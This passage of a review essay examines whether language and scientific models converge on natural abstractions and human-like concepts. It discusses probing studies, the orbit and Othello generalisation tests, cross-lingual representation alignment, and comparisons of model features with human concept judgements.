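| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
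| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Spelling alone predicts a surprising amount, but most of the probes do much better than this baseline. For world places, the larger model's probe recovers 77% of the headroom above it. The exception is New York, where the score of 0.36 is within the margin of error of the spelling baseline, although Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. The New York probe may be picking up only the borough or street number that the names often contain.

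Scores rose with model size in both families, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, probably because it was trained on more text (2 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion). These results fit the idea that models converge on natural abstractions, though a weaker model may have only some of them.

A probe can score highly even if the model has no map. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country and no other information about location. A probe could multiply each country's feature by the latitude of the country's centre and add up the results. It would then place every city in the middle of the right country, and R² would be very high, although the latitudes would be stored only in the probe.

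To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, while leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space, and note that a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

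### What simple word vectors contain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the main tests for world places and historical figures with much simpler learners. A static word embedding gives every word a fixed vector based on which other words appear near it in text. It doesn't process a name in context, so a multi-word name gets the average of its words' vectors. Barenholtz also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which can distinguish between places or people with the same name. These are some of the results for names that have an article vector:

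| Representation | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | R² for year of death | Median error in location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 3,480 km |
| Article vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 758 km |

By R², the article vectors match Pythia on location and Llama-2 on dates, although Pythia's median error is only half as large. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe can't distinguish a model of the world from associations between words. For example, places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, so the same words appear near their names.

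Most of the language models' advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe, on a slightly larger set of places. Within centuries, no model ordered people meaningfully.

Barenholtz also removed everything in the activations that identified the country, and R² fell to 0.01 or less. However, about 96% of the variation in latitude is between countries, so hardly any was left to predict. A new probe trained on the remaining activations still ordered places within countries with a correlation of 0.55. That corresponds to only about 0.01 of the total variation (0.55² × 0.04), so the low R² is compatible with the activations still containing a fair amount of local geography.

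Every representation failed a harder test that left out an entire continent. Predictions for that continent were worse than guessing its average location. This is stronger evidence against a map that a single linear formula can read everywhere than against a map of any kind. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), geographic maps appear in activation space as curved sheets, and a linear probe fitted to one part of a curved sheet can be badly wrong about another part.

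Barenholtz's results are a problem for the claim that language models build a map, but much less of one for the claim that different models converge. Word embeddings and Transformers learn very differently, yet both contain a good deal of information about where places are, and convergence doesn't require that information to come from sophisticated processing. A more serious concern for convergence is that all these systems learned from human text, in which people write about neighbouring places in similar terms.

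### How many dimensions a variable takes up

A linear probe predicts latitude from one weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so it reads a single direction even if the model uses several dimensions for latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to better estimate the number of dimensions by restricting their probes to the directions along which the activations vary most. With only a few of these directions, the probes put places and events in roughly the right order, but predicting the actual coordinates and dates took considerably more. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that space and time are prominent enough to appear in the top dozen directions, out of several thousand.

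The number of directions a model uses to represent a variable can exaggerate how complicated the variable is. Suppose a model represents the year t by the point (t, t²). One number determines the point, but the curve traced as t varies spans two dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics* reports that historical time forms a similar open curve in word embeddings, text-embedding models and large language models. A date's position on the curve is one-dimensional, and a place's position on the curved sheet for geography is two-dimensional, which is about as low as anyone could expect. The paper attributes these shapes to regularities in how words occur together. It proves this for word embeddings and then checks it in larger models.

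The Othello board is a much larger summary. Representing the three possible states of a square takes up to two directions, so the whole board of 64 squares could take up to 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions. The board still holds less information than the history of moves, since many orders of play lead to the same position.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) measures dimensions by intervening on activations. It studies phrases that set up a situation in which a statement holds, such as a past time, a belief or the scene in a painting. The paper looks for eight directions that control which situation the model uses, then changes the activations only along those directions. Directions learned from phrases about the past also worked for phrases about the future, with success rates of 0.81 to 0.90 in three families of models, compared with about 0.3 for eight random directions.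 So each family has a small mechanism shared by several kinds of situation, though this doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same in all three families.

### Orbits without Newton

The strongest counterexample comes from physics. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometric patterns, such as their elliptical shape. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that also applies to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics.

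The training data consisted of the positions of all the bodies, recorded at regular intervals, in 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets orbiting a star. A Transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

Newtonian mechanics describes a planet and its star by their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test whether the Transformer relies on this state, Vafa and colleagues used their "inductive bias probe", which tests how a model generalises instead of reading its activations. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples labelled by a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the Transformer on each. If the Transformer generalises from the Newtonian state, two orbits in similar states should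 receive similar predictions across the copies. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The Transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers next trained the model to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the observations, and its predictions for the rest were poor. An oracle that received the true state and the same proportion of examples did well. They then trained the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Newton's law says that the force F is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search gave a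 different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems, which the paper calls galaxies:

| Sample | Formula that F is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five laws don't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, and that it relies on piecemeal rules that don't generalise.

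The individual formulas deserve caution. In the simulation, a planet's mass is at most 0.001, in units where the star's mass is 0.5 to 5. If the formulas use the same units, either the Galaxy 2 or the Galaxy 5 formula is practically constant, depending on which mass is the planet's. Such a formula probably means that the model's predictions followed no simple law, rather than a strange one.

The test of force strength also depends on the planet's mass, which the model could hardly have learned. The force is proportional to that mass, but a light planet follows almost the same path around a heavy star whatever its mass, so its positions reveal very little about it. Two other experiments largely avoid this problem. In one, the researchers used our solar system and rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which cancels the masses. In the other, they trained a model on pairs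 of bodies with similar masses, where each body's motion visibly affects the other's. This model still generalised badly, and the formula for its predictions was m₁/exp(r).

Even if the model generalises poorly, an ordinary probe might still be able to read the planet's velocity from its activations. Kepler's description is also a good low-dimensional summary. The size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, the planet's position on it and the orbital period are enough to predict every later position, so a learner could make these predictions without calculating a force. In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, two natural latents of the same data determine each other, but calculating one from the other isn't guaranteed to be easy. The orbit experiment is therefore stronger evidence against models adopting the variables a physicist would choose than against models finding a compact summary.

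### What other architectures learned about Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the same kind of test to Othello in five architectures, including two versions of Mamba and two older designs that also read one token at a time. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained copies of a model on small sets of these labels. They then checked whether the predictions were the same for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and usually different for different boards. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

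| Architecture | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained on Othello | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning to predict moves made four of the five models treat identical boards more alike, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that one reason was that every model was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed exactly the same legal moves. When they trained a Mamba model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

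All five architectures tend to group boards in the same way, which is a kind of convergence. But the grouping reflects the information needed for the next prediction, not the board as a human player would describe it. It also carries less information than the board, because two positions with the same legal moves now can lead to different legal moves later.

These results are compatible with the 0.99 accuracy of the linear probe for "mine" and "yours", because the two methods test different things. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled positions to find the board in the activations. The copies in Vafa and colleagues' experiment had only 100 examples, and the labels didn't show that the board was what mattered. A model could encode the board accurately and still rely more on another summary when learning something new. Models that did better on Vafa and colleagues' measures also learned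 other facts about the board more easily, such as which player had more discs.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can read information that none of the model's later computations use, and the usual controls don't detect this. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, give each word a random label to check whether the probe is memorising answers. Random-weight models and Garg's floors show how much of a probe's score comes from the input.

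Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the model. Gurnee and Tegmark identified one neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and set the neuron to different values. Changing this one neuron could change which decade the model predicted. The neuron therefore has some effect on dates, but the experiment involved few examples and gives little evidence of how much the model normally relies on it.

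The layer at which a probe can read a variable is a less reliable guide. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) trained probes for positions and directions in spatial reasoning problems. Their accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the end, and the paper concludes that the spatial information is lost before the layers that produce the answer. But a model might use the information in a middle layer and pass only the result to later layers.

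A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the variable the experimenter chose. Garg re-examines probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained to tell true statements from false ones. In Llama-2-13B, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was right only 7% of the time on statements that one number is smaller than another. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had probably learned something like "the first number is larger", which makes the first kind of statement true and the second kind false. A probe trained on both kinds was right 97% of the time on a different topic, translations between Spanish and English, while a classifier that used only the wording was at chance. The second probe therefore probably detects something close to truth, at least for simple statements.

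A probe can also miss a concept because the experimenter described it awkwardly, as happened with black and white in Othello. Longitude is another likely case because, as *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out, it forms a loop around the Earth. Two islands at 179° east and 179° west are only 2 degrees of longitude apart, but an ordinary linear probe has to give them values 358 degrees apart. Even a model that represents the globe accurately would do badly on this test near the 180° line, where the values jump.

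SAEs learn features without labels, so researchers don't have to choose a variable in advance. If those features are the model's own concepts, they should make good probes, especially when labelled examples are scarce, because the probe only has to pick the right feature from a list. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested this on a large collection of classification tasks. Probes built on SAE features did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Many tasks left little room for improvement, including one where every method scored between 0.968 and 0.986.

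The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because an ordinary probe can use everything in the activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Still, the SAEs' lack of an advantage is evidence against treating an SAE's dictionary as a list of the model's concepts. It is also consistent with the finding that many features change when the SAE is retrained with a new seed.

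## Models trained on different languages and different kinds of data

Most of the models compared so far are Transformers trained on much the same human-written text. The main rival explanation for their agreement is therefore that it comes from their similar architectures and training data, and has little to do with the structure of the world.

Human writing reflects the world as well as human conventions, so it is hard to tell whether a concept in a language model is a natural abstraction or only a convention. If trees are a natural abstraction, people will have a word for them, and a model can learn the concept from how people use the word, just as it could if trees were only a convention. Comparing models that learned about the same things from different data is a better way to tell the two explanations apart.

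### Does convergence depend on the observer?

One version of the rival explanation implies that adding more data wouldn't help, because all data come from observers at a particular scale. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and people choose which scenes to photograph and which subjects to write about. Satellite images and medical scans add to the picture of the world, but only as humans measure it. On this view, models converge on the statistics of the human-scale world, and a model trained on simulations of quantum mechanics might converge on features with no counterpart to chairs or dogs.

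This argument also challenges Wentworth's example of balls bouncing in a box, which is a simple model of a gas. The entropy of a gas depends on how we divide the possible states of its particles into cells, and the laws of motion don't determine that division. An observer who divided the states differently would get different large-scale variables.

Theories at different scales also don't always fit together smoothly. As the wavelength of light shrinks, wave theory should reduce to the simpler ray theory. But where rays focus, ray theory predicts infinite brightness, while real light forms fine fringes that ray theory has no concepts to describe. If physics is a patchwork of such theories, there may be no single set of concepts for every learner to find.

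Much of this is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent relative to a division of a system into parts, so different scales can have different natural latents. The hypothesis also allows each learner to have only some of the abstractions, since a learner that observes only galaxies has no use for the concept of a chair. It does rule out capable learners that observe the same parts of the world but settle on unrelated summaries. Although we can define countless variables by dividing up the states of a gas, chaos soon makes nearly all of them useless for prediction, so this freedom is less of a problem for the hypothesis than it seems.

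A drawback of this reply is that it makes convergence depend on what the learners observe. An AI system trained mainly on data that people never see could have natural concepts that people lack. The reply also leaves open the empirical question of whether today's models agree because of the world or because of the text they were trained on.

### Many languages in one model

Language is one of the easiest parts of a model's training data to vary. French and Chinese texts use different words and grammar, but they describe the same world.

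*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied 23 languages in two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. More than 90% of Llama's training text was English, while Aya's developers designed it for all 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, such as plural number or past tense, the researchers trained a probe on the middle layer. They then used an SAE to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe's output.

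The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models for most properties, so a balanced mixture of languages doesn't seem necessary for features to be shared.

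Brinkmann and colleagues next removed every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages. This lowered the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features was enough to lower it to 64%, so a small group of features carries most of the information that the probes use across languages.

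The researchers also tested whether the model uses these features by changing them while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal strength and checked whether, for example, a present-tense sentence came out in the past tense. Changing one feature was often enough to change the intended grammatical property, and it usually didn't affect the others. For some properties it often failed, and the right strength depended on the property and the language. Extreme strengths sometimes produced nonsense. But the successes are good evidence that the same feature affects the model's output in several languages.

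The amount of sharing is less certain because the SAEs were trained on mostly English text. A feature used only for Turkish would rarely have been active during training, so the SAEs could easily have missed it. Missing such features would make the model's features look more multilingual than they are.

Features for meaning also seem to be shared between languages. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when Claude is asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness are active. These activate a concept of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis would lead us to expect more sharing in a more capable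 model, but a comparison of two models is little evidence of a trend.

Features shared across languages within one network are weaker evidence for convergence than agreement between separate networks would be. A network has limited room, and one feature for plurals takes less space than 23 separate ones. The training data may also encourage sharing, because the languages have names and numerals in common and some documents mix languages. Sharing shows that reusing a concept is efficient, but it doesn't show that another network would learn the same concept.

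*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives another reason to treat sharing within one network separately. The researchers retrained models on different proportions of English and other languages, and found shared representations even when no language was dominant. They think the architecture causes the models to process different languages through a common internal form. If they are right, some of the sharing may reflect how the networks are built more than how the world is structured.

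### A separate model for each language

A stricter test compares networks that have each learned only one language. Zhou and Salhan (2025) proposed such a test for SAE features in *Linguistic Universals*. It uses Goldfish, a family of small models with the same design, each trained on one of 350 languages. The models share no weights or vocabulary.

Features can't be paired by the tokens they are active on when the two models read different languages. Zhou and Salhan would instead run translations of the same sentences through both models, and record the strength of every feature on every sentence. They would then compute the correlation Cᵢⱼ between feature i in one model and feature j in the other, and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing M. The alignment score is the average correlation over the K pairs:

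alignment = (1/K) Σ Cᵢⱼ, summed over the pairs (i, j) in M

They would then link the pairs from many languages into clusters and call a cluster universal if it covers at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages.

One planned baseline would shuffle the order of one model's features before matching, but this can't change the score, because the algorithm will find the same pairs in any order. Shuffling the sentences is a valid baseline, since it breaks the link between translations. The plan also needs a ceiling for the score, which could come from a second SAE trained on the same model and a second model trained on the same language. Zhou and Salhan expect the universal features to include punctuation, numerals and brackets, which would be poor evidence for natural abstractions because writing systems have borrowed these conventions from one another.

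The proposal is an extended abstract and contains no results. No results for the comparison of SAE features seem to have appeared since, so it is still unknown whether models trained on different languages learn matching dictionaries.

There are results for whole activation spaces. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared Goldfish models for nine languages, which form 36 pairs. They gave each pair of models translations of the same sentences and measured CKA, then repeated the measurement with the sentences of one language shuffled. They also compared five larger models, for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, which different research groups had built. These are the average scores for the last layer:

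| Comparison | CKA for translations | CKA for shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish models, whole sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Goldfish models, individual words | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five larger models, whole sentences | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The agreement was well above chance. It also appeared between English and four languages with much less available text, including Swahili and Amharic. But a sentence and its translation tend to have similar lengths, punctuation and numerals. Shuffling removes these similarities along with the match in meaning, so they could account for part of the gap.

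Agreement rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language. It was also higher for languages with similar grammar. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Grammatical distance predicted the scores better than model quality did, with a rank correlation of −0.64. If the models were converging only on the world the sentences describe, grammar should matter less. But speakers of related languages often live near one another and write about similar things, so this correlation may partly reflect the subjects of the texts.

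Zhou and colleagues next fitted a single rotation from one model's activations to another's, using about 4,000 translated sentences per pair of languages. They then rotated the activation for each new sentence and looked for its translation among roughly a thousand candidates. The nearest candidate was correct 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Sentence length and punctuation are very unlikely to explain this accuracy, although names and numbers might help. More flexible maps found the right translation less often. This resembles McCann's result for copies of Pythia with different seeds, but here the models had also learned different languages.

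The last experiment tested whether a model can use the rotated activations. Suppose the English model is given "The capital of France is" and the German model is given a prompt about the capital of Italy. The researchers rotate the English model's activations at "France" and substitute them for the German model's activations at the word for Italy. If the German model can use them, it should become more likely to output "Paris".

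In the German model, rotated English activations succeeded in 85% of 870 cases. Activations from the German model itself succeeded in 98%, and random activations with similar statistics in about 50%. Across five target languages, including Japanese and Chinese, the success rate for rotated English activations ranged from 66 to 85%.

Zhou and colleagues say that the German model's prediction "flips" to the new capital, but their measure counts any rise in that capital's probability as a success. "Paris" could go from very unlikely to slightly less unlikely and still count. They also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language, which probably raises the scores. With a fixed starting layer, rotated English activations still did better than random ones in the German model on all seven types of fact, although the difference was clear for only four. The experiment shows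 that some factual content carries over, but not how often it would change the model's answer.

These results count strongly against the narrowest form of the shared-text explanation, that models agree because they were trained on the same pages. An audit found that at most 0.1% of the text in the non-English collections was English. That is up to 1 megabyte out of 1,000, less than the smallest training set in the study. A broader form of the explanation is still possible, because people everywhere share many concepts and interests, and web text in one language may include translations from another. The models also all share the Transformer architecture. *The Same but Different* studies multilingual and monolingual models of English and Chinese, and reports evidence that they use the same internal circuit in a case study of two tasks. Those models were also trained on human text.

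### Molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models can learn from data other than human writing. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models. Some take the positions of atoms in space as input, others a molecule written as a string of symbols, and others the sequence or structure of a protein. A few are ordinary language models given descriptions of molecules. Many of the 59 are variants of the same design, so the comparison covers fewer than 59 independent models.

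The main measure was a version of CKA that focuses on nearest neighbours. By this measure, models that take strings as input and models that take atomic positions had more similar representations than image and language models do. The similarity between protein sequence models and protein structure models was nearly twice that of the best string-and-position pairs for small molecules.

Edamadaka and colleagues point out that a molecule's string contains nearly the same information as a diagram of which atoms are bonded to which. The molecules in this test were all close to their most stable shape, so the diagram also largely determines the positions of the atoms. The diagram can be recovered from either the string or the positions, which is close to the redundancy condition for a natural latent. Agreement between models that read these different inputs is therefore a better test of the theory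 than agreement between two models that read the same strings.

The study also has some evidence on abstractability. The researchers estimated how many independent numbers it would take to describe where each input lies in a model's activation space. They found it would take about 5 for the collection of small, stable molecules and 8 to 10 for the other collections of molecules and materials, with fairly similar values across model designs. These numbers are small, but they partly reflect how varied each collection is.

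On 1,000 materials, models that predicted energy more accurately also had representations more like those of the best model, UMA Medium. Shared training data could explain some of this trend. UMA's training data included the collection that supplied the test materials, so other models trained on that collection would probably be both more accurate and more like UMA. But the trend also appeared within families of models that had the same training data and differed in size, where it is harder to attribute to overlap with UMA's data.

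MACE-OFF was an exception among the models tested on small molecules. It predicted their energies well, but its representations had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and one of the other accurate models does beat it on a broader test. Even so, a model can evidently do well on a fairly rich task without converging on the usual representation.

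The influence of the data was clearest on familiar inputs, where models of different designs trained on the same collection of materials agreed more than models of the same design trained on different collections. The shared-data explanation predicts this result, which also shows that the physics common to all the collections was not enough to make the models alike. Less accurate models also differed from one another in many ways.

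The pattern changed on large molecules unlike those in the training data, where nearly all the models performed poorly and their representations grouped by model design instead of training data. The models agreed less about nearest neighbours but more about overall distances, because they had defaulted to similar representations that left out important information. High agreement can therefore mean that models lack the same information. Language models may show something similar, since Usama and Chang found more agreement on problems that most models got wrong.

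Scientific data also reflect human choices. Chemists decide which molecules to include, and most of the energies come from approximate calculations based on human theories. But an atom's position is not a human convention, unlike the division of the year into twelve months. The study is good evidence both that models can agree without learning from human descriptions and that their agreement depends on the data they share.

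### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment that separates the explanations would have to vary the world, the descriptions of it and the learner's design independently, which is possible with simulated worlds. Suppose that in one world, someone sometimes heats boxes of gas and sometimes adds gas to them. Temperature and density often change separately, so they are better variables than mixtures of the two. In a second world, heating a box always drives out gas in a fixed proportion, so a single mixture of temperature and density describes every change.

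The experimenters would then write descriptions of both worlds in two artificial languages, one with words for temperature and density and one with words only for mixtures of the two, but enough of them that a reader could work out both quantities. They would train Transformers and Mambas on each combination of world and language, using several seeds, until the models predict well. They would then compare pairs of models by running both on descriptions of the same events and matching features by activity, as Zhou and Salhan propose.

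Each explanation predicts a different pattern of agreement:

| What differs between the two models | If the world drives agreement | If the descriptions drive it | If the design drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | High | Low | High |
| World only | Low | High | High |
| Design only | High | High | Low |

"High" means close to the agreement between models that differ only in their seed, and "low" means close to the agreement between models with random weights. The real results would probably fall in between, and the drop in agreement after each change would show how much that change matters. The experimenters should also test unfamiliar events, since results from the scientific models suggest that design matters more for those.

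An easier version could use real languages. French has separate verbs for knowing a fact (*savoir*) and knowing a person (*connaître*), while English uses "know" for both. If features mainly follow words, a model trained only on English should have one feature for "know", and a model trained only on French should have two. If both models have separate features for the two kinds of knowing, and these match across translations, the words alone can't explain the match. But English speakers also use "know" differently with facts and with people, so this test wouldn't remove the influence of human concepts. Simulated worlds would remove that influence, as long as the experimenters don't build their own concepts into the descriptions.

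## Comparing model concepts with human concepts

Similarity between two models doesn't show that their concepts match human ones. Usama and Chang's models with random weights, for example, were highly similar although they contained no concepts. Likewise, if one description of a feature fits in four models, the models share something, but the feature may still cover different cases from the concept a person has in mind.

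Testing human-compatibility requires data from people. Psychologists have collected such data for decades, such as judgements of how similar two objects are, how typical a robin is of birds, and how strongly a word relates to colour or emotion. Researchers can compare these judgements with a model's answers, the arrangement of its activations, or its individual features. Answers are the weakest evidence, since a model trained on human text could produce human-like answers in many ways. Features are closest to what the hypothesis is about, but fewer studies have compared them with human data.

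### Everyday objects

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found fairly close agreement between people and the activations of Llama 3 70B. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model sees examples of descriptions paired with the right words, then has to supply the word for a new description. For 1,854 everyday objects, the model gave the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

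The researchers took the activation at the last arrow, just before the model answers, as its representation of the concept. A description avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat". They then compared these representations with four kinds of human judgement:

| Human judgement | Llama 3 70B | Word vectors (FastText) | Sense vectors (DeConf) | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two concepts (rank correlation) | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 | – |
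| Odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% | 67.7% |
| Category of an object | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% | – |
| Ratings, such as the size of animals (median rank correlation) | 0.817 | – | – | 0.954 |

Random guessing would give 33.3% accuracy at picking the odd one out, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 67.7%. Llama covers 56% of the distance between these figures, modestly more than the 48% covered by the sense vectors, which combine word vectors with a hand-built dictionary database. Llama did worst when people had relied on colour or texture, which text conveys less fully than pictures do.

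The category result comes from an easy test. Xu and colleagues averaged the representations in each category and checked whether a left-out object was closest to its own category's average. They excluded objects that belong to more than one category, which a model would be most likely to sort differently from people. A definition may also name the category, as "a large bird" does, and the FastText vectors had no access to the definitions. The test also supplies the human categories, so it can't show that the model would have formed them itself.

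The worry about definitions applies less to the ratings. To predict the size of animals, for example, the researchers subtracted the representation of the smallest animal from that of the largest and measured where the others fell along this direction. The rank correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations of category and property. As with a probe, a person chose the property, so a high correlation shows only that the information is easy to read from the representations.

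The study also found that, among 67 language models, those that arranged the concepts more like Llama 3 70B did better at the task, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Better models therefore seem to converge on an arrangement that matches human judgement fairly well, at least for concrete objects. Xu and colleagues leave abstract concepts to later work and caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when they produce ordinary text.

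### Abstract words

Many of the things people want from an AI system, such as justice, are abstract, though whether human values are natural abstractions is a separate question. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared people with 21 language models on abstract words and found much less agreement.

Researchers repeated two psychology experiments with language models. In these experiments, people list the properties a word brings to mind. For "sympathy", someone might list a hug (something the senses can detect), friends (social), joy (an internal state) and the sun (a mere association). For each word, the researchers calculated the share of properties in each of these four categories. For each category, they then calculated the correlation between the human and model shares across 293 abstract nouns, and averaged the four correlations.

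The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.375, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models gave too many associations and too few emotions and other internal states. In the second experiment, which used different categories and 236 abstract words, the best score was 0.361 and the human ceiling was 0.909.

Another language model sorted the properties into categories, but its mistakes can't explain the gap. When the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014. A more serious problem with the first experiment is that the human participants responded to German words and the models to English translations. The second experiment used English instructions and words and produced similar results, so translation is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

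The human ceilings make the gap look larger than it would be for one person, because they compare the average answers of two panels. In the second experiment, each panel had about 30 people. If ρ is the typical correlation between two individuals, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives

0.909 = 30ρ / (1 + 29ρ)

so ρ is about 0.25. One person's answers would then have a correlation of about √(0.25 × 0.909), or 0.48, with the panel's average. The best model still does worse than this, even though its score averages ten runs. But 0.36 against 0.48 is a far smaller gap than 0.36 against 0.91.

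On concrete words, the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.53 (the paper gives the ceiling as 0.92 in one place and 0.97 in another), and the models resembled people about as much as they resembled one another. On abstract words, they resembled one another considerably more than they resembled people. Someone who compared only the models could easily have mistaken this agreement for evidence that they had learned the human concepts.

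### Does model size close the gap?

Whether larger models are more human-like depends on the task. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, and compared the ratings with those of people. The table gives the correlation with people for the smallest and largest model tested in each of five families:

| Family and sizes | Abstract words, first experiment | Abstract words, second experiment | Concrete words | Ratings on named dimensions |
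|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 0.27, 0.20 | 0.31, 0.26 | 0.42, 0.45 | 0.30, 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.28, 0.38 | 0.18, 0.23 | 0.34, 0.47 | 0.34, 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Qwen3, 4B and 8B | 0.31, 0.37 | 0.22, 0.32 | 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B and 30B | 0.30, 0.29 | 0.19, 0.24 | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.46, 0.67 |

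The larger model did better on concrete words in all five families, though it remained far below the ceiling. On abstract words, it was sometimes better and sometimes worse. Size helped most with the ratings, where the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.76. The paper gives two estimates of the human ceiling for ratings, 0.89 and 0.78, so this score is either fairly close to the ceiling or almost at it.

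Most of the improvement in ratings was on sensory dimensions, where Gemma's correlation rose from −0.09 at the smallest size to 0.70 at the largest. Even small models rated emotional and social content fairly well, but ratings of movement stayed poor in many of the largest models.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these dimensions when a question names them but don't draw on them as people do when answering freely. Their results fit this conclusion but are only moderate evidence against human-compatibility. Two people could agree about which acts are unjust even if one associates injustice with courtrooms and the other with anger. Asking people and models to judge the same cases would test more directly whether they share the concept.

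### Compression and detail

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) make a different case against human-like concepts, arguing that models compress more aggressively than people do. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments and grouped the items' embeddings (vectors from the model's input layer or a later one) using k-means, a standard method for finding tight clusters.

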